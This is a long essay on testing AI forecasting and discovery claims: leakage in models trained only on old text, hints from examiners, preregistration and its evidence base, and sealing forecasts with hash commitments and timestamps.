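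TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it recalled almost no earlier ones either. When a model recalls little of its training text, the test will also miss most of the later events that leaked into that text. TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of earlier events on the lenient score. If it recalls leaked events equally well, its 0.6% on later events suggests that about 3% of them were in its training text. The real share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one, or lower, because some answers counted as correct on the lenient score may be good guesses.

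The test can also miss known leaks. Talkie scored 0.0% on the strict measure for later events, yet it can name the US president of 1936, six years after its cutoff.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the catalogue, which sometimes dates a journal by the year its first volume appeared. A journal founded before 1913 could bring decades of later volumes into the training text. Such leaks would especially damage Hassabis's test, because physicists publish in journals, many of them much older than general relativity.

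#### Modern teachers

A model trained only on old text can continue a passage but is poor at answering questions. Developers usually fix this by training it further on example questions and answers, which can introduce modern knowledge. GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern language model had written freely. If it describes light as coming in packets of energy, an examiner will have to work out whether the idea came from reasoning about nineteenth-century physics or from those answers.

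Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this with TypewriterLM. Each example answer could use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke the rule. Modern models still had some influence, since Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions and a modern model chose which examples to keep, but people checked those questions for later knowledge. The restriction did little harm to the model's performance. In paired comparisons of answers to general questions, TypewriterLM beat GPT-1900 between 42% and 47% of the time, depending on the version.

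Rewards can also introduce modern ideas into a model trained on old text. Suppose a developer has such a model write 16 answers to each physics question, has a modern model grade them, and trains the old-text model to write more like the best one. The modern model's training covered relativity, so it will tend to give higher grades to sentences that resemble the theory. After enough rounds, the old-text model will write such sentences more often, even though its training included no modern texts.

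#### Too weak to be Einstein

These models are far too weak for Hassabis's test. On a set of difficult grade-school science questions, mostly with four options, GPT-1900 got 23.9% right before question-and-answer training, TypewriterLM 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6%. The questions are in modern English, which puts the old-text models at some disadvantage.

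If TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, that would therefore be weak evidence about AI in general. Its training text is also a poor match for what Einstein knew. The text is all in English, whereas Einstein published in German, and only 0.13% of it comes from the collection of scientific papers that Luo and colleagues included. Most of it dates from the nineteenth century, so it probably contains little physics from the last few years before the cutoff.

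### Hints from an examiner who knows the theory

Even a strong model with no leaks could get the answer from its examiner. These invented prompts show how the hints can grow:

| Prompt | What the examiner adds from later knowledge |
|---|---|
| What is the greatest weakness of present-day physics? | Very little |
| Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Why? | Which of many unexplained observations will turn out to matter |
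| Why, if no unseen matter near the Sun is responsible? | That a popular explanation of the time is wrong |
| A man in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. What follows for light? | Einstein's key idea of 1907, which is new to a model with a cutoff of 1900 |
| Could gravity be a curvature of space and time? | The answer |

Answering yes to the last prompt shows only that a model can agree. The middle prompts are harder to judge. Physicists in 1911 knew about Mercury's orbit, so it seems fair to mention it, but they also knew of many other puzzles that had nothing to do with gravity. A fairer prompt would list twenty open problems of the time and let the model choose.

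Examiners can also read the modern theory into a vague answer. Suppose a model trained on text from before 1900 writes: "Heavy bodies alter the condition of the space around them, and thereby the path of whatever passes." A modern reader will think of curved spacetime. A Victorian physicist might have meant that matter compresses the ether, the substance then thought to carry light. The model could also be repeating the mathematician William Clifford, who suggested in 1870 that matter might be nothing but small variations in the curvature of space. Clifford's idea contained no equations for gravity, so a model that repeats it has not discovered general relativity.

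Requiring a number makes the match much harder to fake, provided the number is well chosen. Mercury's unexplained motion, about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), is a poor choice because astronomers already knew it and could adjust a theory to fit. In 1894 Asaph Hall accounted for it by changing the power in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. The bending of starlight is a better choice. In 1911 Einstein estimated it at about 0.83 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun, but his finished theory, general relativity, gives about 1.7. A model that only repeats the literature up to 1911 will give the lower figure, and one that has worked out general relativity should give the higher.

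When the model answers in words, the examiner can mix its text with passages by physicists of the period who never arrived at general relativity, and give them all to a judge who doesn't know which is which. If the judge finds the theory in those passages too, the matching rule is too generous.

The examiner can also test the prompts by writing a second series that gives as much help but leads towards a failed theory, such as one in which the ether grows denser near the Sun. If the model accepts the ether theory as readily as curved space, its agreement with Einstein came from the prompts. Fischhoff's false endings served a similar purpose in his experiments on hindsight.

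## Preregistration: whether and why committing first matters

General relativity explained the known drift in Mercury's orbit and predicted how far the Sun bends starlight. Both facts fit the theory, but many people find the prediction more impressive. Philosophers call it prediction when a theory implies something nobody has yet observed, and accommodation when it fits what people already knew. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does.

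In preregistration, researchers make a dated, unalterable record of their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results. This is useful only if it matters whether the claim or the evidence came first.

### The argument that timing is irrelevant

John Maynard Keynes, better known as an economist, wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". His view rests on an argument like this:

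1. How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on what the claim is, what the evidence is, and what else we know.
2. The date on which somebody first made the claim changes none of these.
3. So the date makes no difference to the support.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also quotes Keynes's explanation of why people think it matters that a claim came before the evidence. Someone who makes a claim before seeing the evidence usually has another reason for it. An analyst who warned in March that attackers would close a particular port may have known that the port's software was out of date. That knowledge and the attack together support the analyst's view better than the attack would alone. Keynes thought that making a claim first adds nothing to its value if the claim is only a guess.

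Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argues that whether a person had already seen the evidence can affect how strongly it supports their claim. In his example, one person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, reads back the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same claim about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 results fit it. But people Maher asked gave the 100th toss about a 50% chance of being heads in the first case and a chance near 100% in the second, because successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method and reading back known results is not.

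Suppose one person in a thousand can foresee coin tosses, and someone we chose in advance calls ten in a row correctly. A guesser does that once in 1,024 tries, so the chance that this person can foresee tosses is now about 51%, and the chance that their next call will be right is about 75%. If they had only read back ten known results, the chance that their next call will be right would still be about 50%.

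Maher finds the same pattern in the history of chemistry. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 elements in his table by atomic weight and predicted three new ones to fill gaps. Most chemists were sceptical until the first of these, gallium, was found. Their confidence in the other two predictions then rose sharply. Gallium added little data, only one element to the 62 in the table, so Maher thinks chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted it. Historians still disagree about how much the prediction itself counted.

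Maher's argument gives us a reason to care whether a forecaster had already seen the results only when we are unsure whether they are reliable or guessing. Committing first therefore matters most for unfamiliar forecasters, such as a newly released model.

Committing first also matters less when the claim follows an obvious pattern. In the philosopher Marc Lange's version of the coin-toss example, the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Most people would then expect the next toss to continue the pattern, whether somebody had predicted the sequence or only watched it.

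### Fudging and overfitting

Peter Lipton, another philosopher, gave a different reason to prefer predictions. Someone who already knows the result can adjust a theory until it fits, and the adjustment may be bad. Chemists once believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. After chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This fitted the measurements but made little sense given everything else chemists knew.

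A reader who notices such a fudge can discount the theory without knowing when it was proposed. But fudges can be hard to notice, especially for the person who made them. Someone who didn't know the result could not have fudged the theory to fit it, so readers who can't judge the theory themselves can rely on the timing instead.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) makes a similar argument about statistics. Measurements contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts will fit the errors along with the real pattern. This overfitting makes the theory worse at predicting new data. In their example, Penny Predictor forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes hers.

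Statisticians can correct for overfitting with a formula by Hirotugu Akaike:

estimated accuracy = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose Annie's theory has ten adjustable parameters and a log probability of −20, and Penny's has three and a log probability of −25. Annie's theory fits the existing data better, but subtracting the number of parameters from each log probability gives −30 for Annie and −28 for Penny, so Penny's theory should predict new data better. Anyone who can see both equations can do this calculation without knowing who had seen the data before proposing a theory. That information is useful to someone who can't see both equations.

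For most claims of AI foresight, statistical penalties for adjustable parameters can't replace preregistration. An evaluator who decides after the event that "growing pressure" on ports meant a ransomware attack on a shipping line has adjusted the claim to fit the data, but nobody can count the parameters in that decision.

On these accounts, timing matters because it is a sign that nobody fitted the claim to the result. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism, and it is compatible with much of what Keynes wrote. It implies that old evidence can sometimes support a theory as well as new evidence does. The philosopher Elie Zahar counted Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for general relativity because, in his view, Einstein had not used it to build the theory. But outsiders can check a dated record far more easily than they can check what somebody had in mind.

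### HARKing and researcher degrees of freedom

The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing in 1998 for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis drawn from the results as if it had come first. A company would be HARKing if it tested its model's forecasts on elections, sport, weather and share prices, found that the model beat the baseline only on sport, and then published a paper that opened with reasons to expect language models to be good at forecasting sport. The finding about sport may be true, but readers will wrongly think that the company chose the hypothesis before seeing the results and that the results could have refuted it.

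Researchers can also start with an honest hypothesis and then adjust the analysis. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices open to researchers during a study. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) lists examples such as how many participants to recruit, which outliers to drop and which variables to control for. Even researchers who aren't looking for a particular answer may choose differently once they have seen the data.

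An AI evaluation offers similar choices. Suppose a model without skill makes 20 claims, each with a 30% chance of coming true. It will get ten or more right about 5% of the time. If the evaluator can choose among three prompts, two matching rules and two ways of excluding unclear questions, there are 12 possible results. If those results were independent, at least one would show ten or more right 45% of the time. In practice they are correlated, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

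A good preregistration removes most of these choices. It states the hypothesis, the variables and how the researchers will measure them, the sample size, the rules for excluding data, the procedure and the statistical analysis. Researchers may still explore the data in other ways if they label those results exploratory. They may also depart from the plan if they have a good reason and disclose the change.

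### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did.

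Investigators had recorded their outcomes in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication for all 25 later trials and for none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in about half the later trials, not far from the earlier rate.

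Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective alternative rather than a placebo, and ties to drug companies should have produced more positive results, not fewer. But standard heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running the trials. Every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline.

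The dates in the study's tables are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so many were probably under way before they were registered. Registration may still have come early enough, because investigators in a blinded trial normally don't know which group is doing better until the end. But registering a trial before publication is a weaker safeguard than registering it before the first patient enrolls.

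### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration

A researcher who preregisters a study can still leave a disappointing result unpublished. Registered reports are meant to prevent this. The 2025 guide *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that, before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan and agrees to publish the paper. The agreement holds whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

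*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers are unlikely to predict their results correctly 96% of the time.

Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record than registered reports. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They had predicted that the preregistered studies would have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. They also describe two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, that grouped ordinary preregistrations with registered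 reports.

| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results with registration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration | No lower than without | |

The pattern suggests that a journal's promise to publish accounts for much of the drop in positive results, because failures also get published and counted. But researchers chose how to publish in all four comparisons. They may pick registered reports for riskier ideas, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format had no effect on bias. The preregistered studies in the last comparison also had larger samples, which detect real effects more often. This could have hidden a fall in false positives.

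Parapsychology, the field behind the remote-viewing experiments, offers a rough way to tell these explanations apart. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests for them should come out significant by chance. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that parapsychologists used an early form of registered report long before other psychologists did. An earlier analysis, *Registered reports*, found that 11 of 131 tests in such reports were significant, or 8.4% (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%). In papers without registration, 66 of 232 were, or 28.4%. The registered rate is close to the 5% expected by chance, and the unregistered rate is far above it. The topics of the studies did not explain the difference.

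According to the review *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher on rigour and no lower on novelty or creativity, which is evidence against some researchers' worry that a fixed plan leads to dull research.

### Comparing the paper with the plan

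A preregistration protects readers only if somebody compares it with the published paper. Claesen and colleagues did this for papers that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or the plan lacked basic details, such as the planned analysis.

Only two of the remaining 27 studies followed their plans completely, and one more disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the paper did not fully disclose, most often to the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12).

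Many deviations are harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and disclosed it. But the choice of exclusions and analysis can easily decide whether a result is significant, and a reader who trusts the badge won't know anything changed. These studies were some of the first in psychology to be preregistered, so later ones may be better.

Medical trials had similar problems even though registration was well established. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They did not count changes that the paper declared, but still found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). The papers reported 365 new outcomes without saying they were not in the original plan, an average of more than five per trial.

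Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The team added two outcomes to its own study after writing the plan, and it names both in its paper.

### The retraction of a paper on rigour

*High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. It covered 16 findings from a project that used preregistration, large samples and open methods. Its authors included Brian Nosek, who co-wrote *The Preregistration Revolution* and runs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who helped introduce the idea of researcher degrees of freedom.

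A news report, *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, gives the retracted paper's replication rate as 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses. Protzko and colleagues concluded that this high rate justified confidence in their methods. A larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replicated 151 of 274 claims, or 55%.

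The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but within two weeks readers were looking for the preregistration. According to the blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the critics had written to the authors, who could not yet say whether the main analyses matched any plan. The project had set out to study the "decline effect", in which findings seem to weaken as scientists keep investigating them. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer later argued in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability had not been its original question.

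The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which lists three problems: the study's hypotheses were misstated, the measures and analyses behind the headline claim were not preregistered, and outcomes and analyses were chosen "with knowledge of the data". In the terms used here, the paper presented a postdiction as a prediction.

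Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, quotes the authors' response: "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." One of the critics rejected this account in a comment on Hullman's post and argued that the paper obscured the project's original purpose. Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, found that the paper was inconsistent about which effects counted as the original discoveries. This inconsistency makes the 86% hard to interpret even if nobody intended to mislead.

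The case shows that "preregistered" is too vague a description of a project. Researchers can preregister many parts of a project and still choose its headline measure afterwards, so readers need to know whether the plan covers the analysis behind the claim. The retraction does not show that preregistration fails to improve replication. The study could not have settled that question, because it had no comparison group of similar projects without these practices.

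### Is preregistration worthwhile?

Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Their argument, which partly resembles Keynes's, is that when a prediction follows clearly from a good theory, anyone can derive it at any time, so registering it adds nothing. They also argued that registering a prediction does not improve a theory so loose that it could have produced many different ones.

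Hullman is also sceptical after her experience with the retracted paper. She advises researchers to preregister if they find it helpful, but not to expect it to turn their results into solid science. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed in a comment, but added that preregistration helps indirectly, because it makes it harder to get impressive results from a bad study and so gives researchers less reason to run one.

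The best reply to the critics comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed the test had it been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mayo's example of a teacher who averages a class's exam scores and then states the average. The stated average comes entirely from the data, but it passes a severe test because a wrong average would not match the scores. Likewise, an evaluator can calculate a model's Brier score after the event without making the score less credible.

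Mayo contrasts this with a study that correlated many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. A hypothesis based on one of the strong correlations has not passed a severe test, because the researchers would probably have found some strong correlations even if no real connections existed.

Readers therefore need to know what the researchers would have reported if the data had been different in order to judge how severe a test was. A preregistration contains that information, which even a perfect theory does not. This answers the first part of the critics' argument. Preregistration matters even more for AI forecasts, because there is usually no theory from which an outsider could derive what a model should predict.

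The second part of their argument still stands, because a hit on a vague claim means very little even if somebody preregistered it.

Not every decision made after seeing the data is a bad one. In 1919 astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse. Two sets of results supported Einstein, and a third seemed to contradict him. The astronomers discarded the third because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right, since there was good evidence that the measurements were unreliable. The philosopher Robert Hudson disagrees. There would have been less to argue about if the astronomers had written down before the eclipse how distorted an image had to be for them to discard it.

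### What to lock in an AI evaluation

An evaluator of AI foresight should fix at least these things before seeing any outcomes:

| What to lock | What to write down | What an evaluator could otherwise do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, system prompt and search tools | Report whichever version did best |
| Prompts | The full text, including background material | Reword the question until the answer fits |
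| Number of runs | How many, and how to combine the answers | Keep the luckiest run |
| Claim extraction | Which statements count, and how to treat "if", "may" and missing dates | Leave out the claims that failed |
| Matching rule | Which events fulfil each claim, by when, and according to which source | Accept a shipping line in place of a port |
| Judge | Which person or model, with what instructions and information | Ask a more generous judge |
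| Exclusions | Which faults justify dropping a question or a run | Discover that the missed questions were badly worded |
| Main measure | One score and its chance baseline | Lead with the most flattering number |
| End of the test | A date or a number of questions | Stop while the model is ahead |

The plan should also cover foreseeable problems, such as a company withdrawing the model halfway through the test or two judges disagreeing. An evaluator who has written "if the model becomes unavailable, we will score the forecasts made up to that day" doesn't have to make that decision while looking at the scores.

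Good rules are hard to write without trying them out. Evaluators can run a pilot on questions they will not use in the real test, fix whatever goes wrong, and then lock the plan. They should report that they ran the pilot and keep its results out of the final score.

Preregistration is also possible for old text, though it gives weaker protection. Someone who finds a scenario that a model wrote in 2024 can still register the extraction rule, the matching rule and the main measure before comparing the scenario with events. But they probably know much of the news already, and may unintentionally write rules that suit it. So extraction and judging still need to be outcome-blind.

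Finally, an evaluator can get the main benefit of registered reports by promising before the test to publish by a certain date, whatever the results are. A company that tests its own model has a reason to stay silent after a bad result, and such a promise would make the silence noticeable.

### A locked test of physics reasoning

Dong Zhang (2026) locked most of the items on this list in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. The test is not about forecasting, but its pass marks depend on rules written in ordinary language. Most matching rules are written this way too, and such rules are easy to relax after a disappointing result.

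The models had to work out the physics of three unfamiliar worlds from descriptions of what people there would see. In one world, a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration. In another, which follows Aristotle's physics, heavier things fall faster. In the third, "Decay World", every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. Each model had to find the rules, restate them precisely, use them to predict what would happen in new situations, and review its own work.

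For each world, Zhang fixed the prompts, the criteria for passing, the judging scripts and the expected results in one file before producing any test data. The file carries a cryptographic fingerprint that exposes any later edit. The program stopped if a company's server returned a different model version from the planned one. Two language models, one Claude and one GPT, judged every answer. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in a round, a threshold Zhang had also registered, a person reviewed the disputed ones.

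Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, each attempted every world five times. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none in Decay World.

The choice of main measure affected these numbers. To pass in the first two worlds, a model also needed a well-organised set of rules without repetition. GPT-5.5 failed three attempts in the first world for this reason alone. If only the physics had counted, the passes would have been 9, 6 and 0 instead of 6, 6 and 0. That would have better fitted Zhang's advance ranking of the worlds as easy, medium and hard, so an evaluator who was free to choose the measure after seeing the results might well have dropped the requirement.

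The record also shows that Zhang wrongly predicted the most common mistake in Decay World, expecting models to assume that some hidden quantity, such as energy, was draining away. That mistake accounted for only one of the eight failures to find the rules. More often, the models failed to see that a single rate applied to everything. Without the locked file, Zhang could easily have misremembered predicting this more common mistake.

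Locking a plan in advance has limits. Zhang's headline results for the first two worlds come from a later round, with its own locked plan, in which the prompt also asked for a small and well-organised set of rules. Zhang discloses this, but the earlier round was in effect a pilot, because its results could inform the new plan. Locking a plan also preserves any flaws in it. Both judges came from the same families as two of the models under test, and the third model, Gemini, passed only one of its 15 attempts. Gemini's mistakes may fully explain its low score, since it often fell back on ordinary physics, but a judge from a fourth company would have removed the doubt about whether the judges favoured their own families.

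## Sealed forecasts: fixing the prediction before the event

In July 1610 Galileo pointed his telescope at Saturn and saw what Science News describes as a bright body closely flanked by two dimmer ones. He wasn't ready to publish, but he wanted to be able to prove later that he had seen them first. According to MathPages, he sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and others a jumble of letters and told them it was a coded description of his latest discovery:

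smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras

The letters spell *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, which Futility Closet's *Lo!* (2008) translates as "I have observed the most distant planet to have a triple form". Kepler rearranged them into *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, a greeting to twin children of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars* explains that Kepler already expected Mars to have two moons because it lies between Earth, which had one known moon, and Jupiter, which had four.

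Kepler misread the message, and his reasoning was also wrong, since Jupiter has dozens of moons. But Mars does have two moons, which astronomers found in 1877. Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars* adds that Kepler misread another of Galileo's anagrams, about Venus, as a report of a red spot on Jupiter, and Jupiter does have one.

Kepler's sentence about Mars uses the same 37 letters as Galileo's sentence about Saturn, if u and v count as one letter. Galileo's anagram so fitted two different claims, and a dishonest astronomer could have waited to see which one came true. Modern seals avoid this problem by fixing the exact wording, but a sealed warning of "growing pressure" on ports would still be too vague to score.

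### What a seal can prove

A seal can establish that a forecast existed by a certain date, that nobody has altered it since, and that nobody read it early. Most records establish only some of this:

| Record | Existed by the date? | Unaltered? | Unread before the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on the forecaster's computer | No, the owner can change the date | No | Nobody can check |
| Social media post | Yes, if the site's date is reliable | Only if the site reveals edits | No |
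| Newspaper article | Yes | Yes | No |
| Letter in a notary's safe | Yes, if the notary is honest | Yes, if the notary is honest | Yes, if the notary is honest |
| Published digest (explained below) | Yes, if someone else dated it | Yes | Yes, unless the forecaster shares the file |

None of these records proves that the forecaster made only one forecast. A newspaper published the chatbots' predicted dates for the attack on Iran beforehand, but people still gave credit selectively.

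People who read a forecast before the event can spoil the test in two ways. Other forecasters can copy it, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence. Readers can also act on the forecast and change the event. If a respected model forecasts that a cyberattack will close a certain port in June, the port's operators may fix its software, and the forecast will fail because people believed it. A warning that a share price is about to collapse may instead cause the collapse.

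When a forecast is sealed, a port manager can't act on its warning, and outsiders can't point out ambiguities in its wording while there is still time to fix them. A good compromise is to publish the question and the rule for settling it, and seal only the probability.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string called its digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. With the common function SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The only known practical way to find an unknown file from its SHA-256 digest is to guess the file and check.

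A forecaster can use such a function to seal a forecast:

1. Write the forecast in a file, such as "There is a 30% chance that a cyberattack will close a large European port for at least 24 hours before the end of June."
2. Add a long random string to the file.
3. Calculate the digest and publish it somewhere that an independent party will date it. Keep the file secret.
4. After June, publish the file, including the random string.
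5. Anyone can now calculate the file's digest and compare it with the published one. If they match, the forecaster has not changed a character.

The random string prevents readers from guessing the forecast and checking their guess against the digest. If the file contained only "yes" or "no", a reader could calculate both digests and see which matched. Longer forecasts are not much safer if a reader can guess the wording. A forecast that names one of 30 ports, one of 365 days and a whole-number percentage has about 1.1 million possible versions, and a laptop can try them all in about a second. A random string of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion of them per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

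The forecaster must also be unable to make two files with the same digest, because the digest could then fit more than one claim, as Galileo's anagram did by accident. The older function MD5 fails this test. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published the MD5 digest of their "prediction" of the next US president. They had prepared 12 documents with that digest, each naming a different winner.

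### Sealing every possible answer

A secure hash function doesn't stop a forecaster from sealing several forecasts separately and opening only the right one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. The stock swindler described earlier needed 1,024 letters to be sure of one perfect record, but a computer can seal all 1,024 sets in a fraction of a second. The random strings make the digests look unrelated, so if the forecaster posts them from different accounts, nobody can tell that they belong together. After the tenth event, the forecaster opens the correct set and leaves the other 1,023 sealed.

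Three rules together prevent most of this:

- Forecasters must enter every digest in one public register, under their real names.
- The register numbers the entries, so a missing one is noticeable.
- Forecasters must open every entry on a fixed date. An unopened entry gets the worst possible score, which is 1 under the Brier rule.

Without the last rule, a forecaster could claim to have lost the files that turned out to be wrong. The rule would require someone who had sealed all 1,024 sets to open every one, and their average score would be exactly five correct answers out of ten.

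In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) applied much of this to financial markets. They looked for prices that were rising unsustainably and forecast when each rise would end. They kept the forecasts secret because of "potential issues of liability, ethics and speculation", and published the digests on a public preprint server, which dates each version and keeps the old ones. They promised to open every forecast about six months later, whether or not it had succeeded. They also said they were running no similar experiment elsewhere, but readers had no way to check this.

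The first version of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* used MD5 digests to seal its forecasts. Four days later, after people raised concerns, Sornette and colleagues added stronger SHA-2 digests. The third volume (2010) dropped MD5.

Sornette and colleagues opened all four forecasts in May 2010. Brazilian shares and gold had changed course within the forecast periods. A European bond index had done so just before the forecast, and cotton was still rising. That could count as two successes out of four, but a generous reader could add the bond index, because the bubble had been real, and cotton, because its turn might still come. They had said at the start that they had no precise definition of success, and they had not calculated how often results this good would occur by chance. The seals prove that nobody rewrote the forecasts, but the number of successes still depends on decisions made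 after the outcomes.

A more recent register comes from a contest run by the Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that looks for formulas for mathematical constants. In July 2026 it invited people to use AI to prove a list of formulas. Its website shows a SHA-256 digest for each submission, with the sender's name and the time to the second. The digests don't reveal what the files contain, but anyone can see that one entry arrived a few minutes after the deadline and that two of the files were submitted twice.

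One participant made more than 20 entries. This does little harm in a proof contest, because submitting more proofs doesn't make a false one true. A forecasting contest would have to count all of those entries.

### Who dates the seal?

A forecaster who controls the register could add a digest after the event and give it an earlier date, so somebody else has to supply the date. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, used two methods to get outside dates. In the first, a commercial timestamp authority signed each digest together with the time. Anyone can check the signed receipt offline, but they have to trust the authority's clock and honesty.

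The second method, OpenTimestamps, sends the digest to public servers, which combine it with many others and record the result in the Bitcoin blockchain. Changing an old entry would be extremely expensive. In both methods the outside party receives only the digest, so the forecast stays secret.

A timestamp gives the latest date the forecaster could have written the file, but not how many other files they stamped. A single Bitcoin entry can cover thousands of files, and the owner can reveal one without the rest, so timestamps can't replace a register.

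Long-lived seals also depend on cryptography that someone may break later. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so the announcement is not evidence that any hash function or timestamp has failed. But anyone who could forge an authority's signature could make a receipt with a false date. A forecaster who seals a prediction about 2050 should use both methods and renew the timestamps as standards change.

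### When the forecaster is a changing service

A digest can prove what a text contained on 1 March, but not that a particular model wrote it. The person who sealed the text may have edited the model's answer or written the whole thing.

Running the model again after the event is a poor way to check what it predicted. The developer may have updated or withdrawn it, and even an unchanged model gives varying answers. If the model can search the web, it may now find the outcome. So the forecaster has to seal the evidence along with the answer: the complete output of every run, the exact model version reported by the service, the prompt and settings, and copies of the pages the model read. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the forecaster can also seal a digest of them, and others can later run the same model on the saved pages.

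A model can change even during a short test. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, the ten unpublished mathematics problems that Google DeepMind's Aletheia also attempted. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the model was still in training that week. It solved two problems at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

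Choosing among attempts does less damage to a forecast, as long as the choice comes before the event. Someone who picks one of five answers in March can't use news from April. A correct forecast is still a real success, but the credit belongs to the person and the model together.

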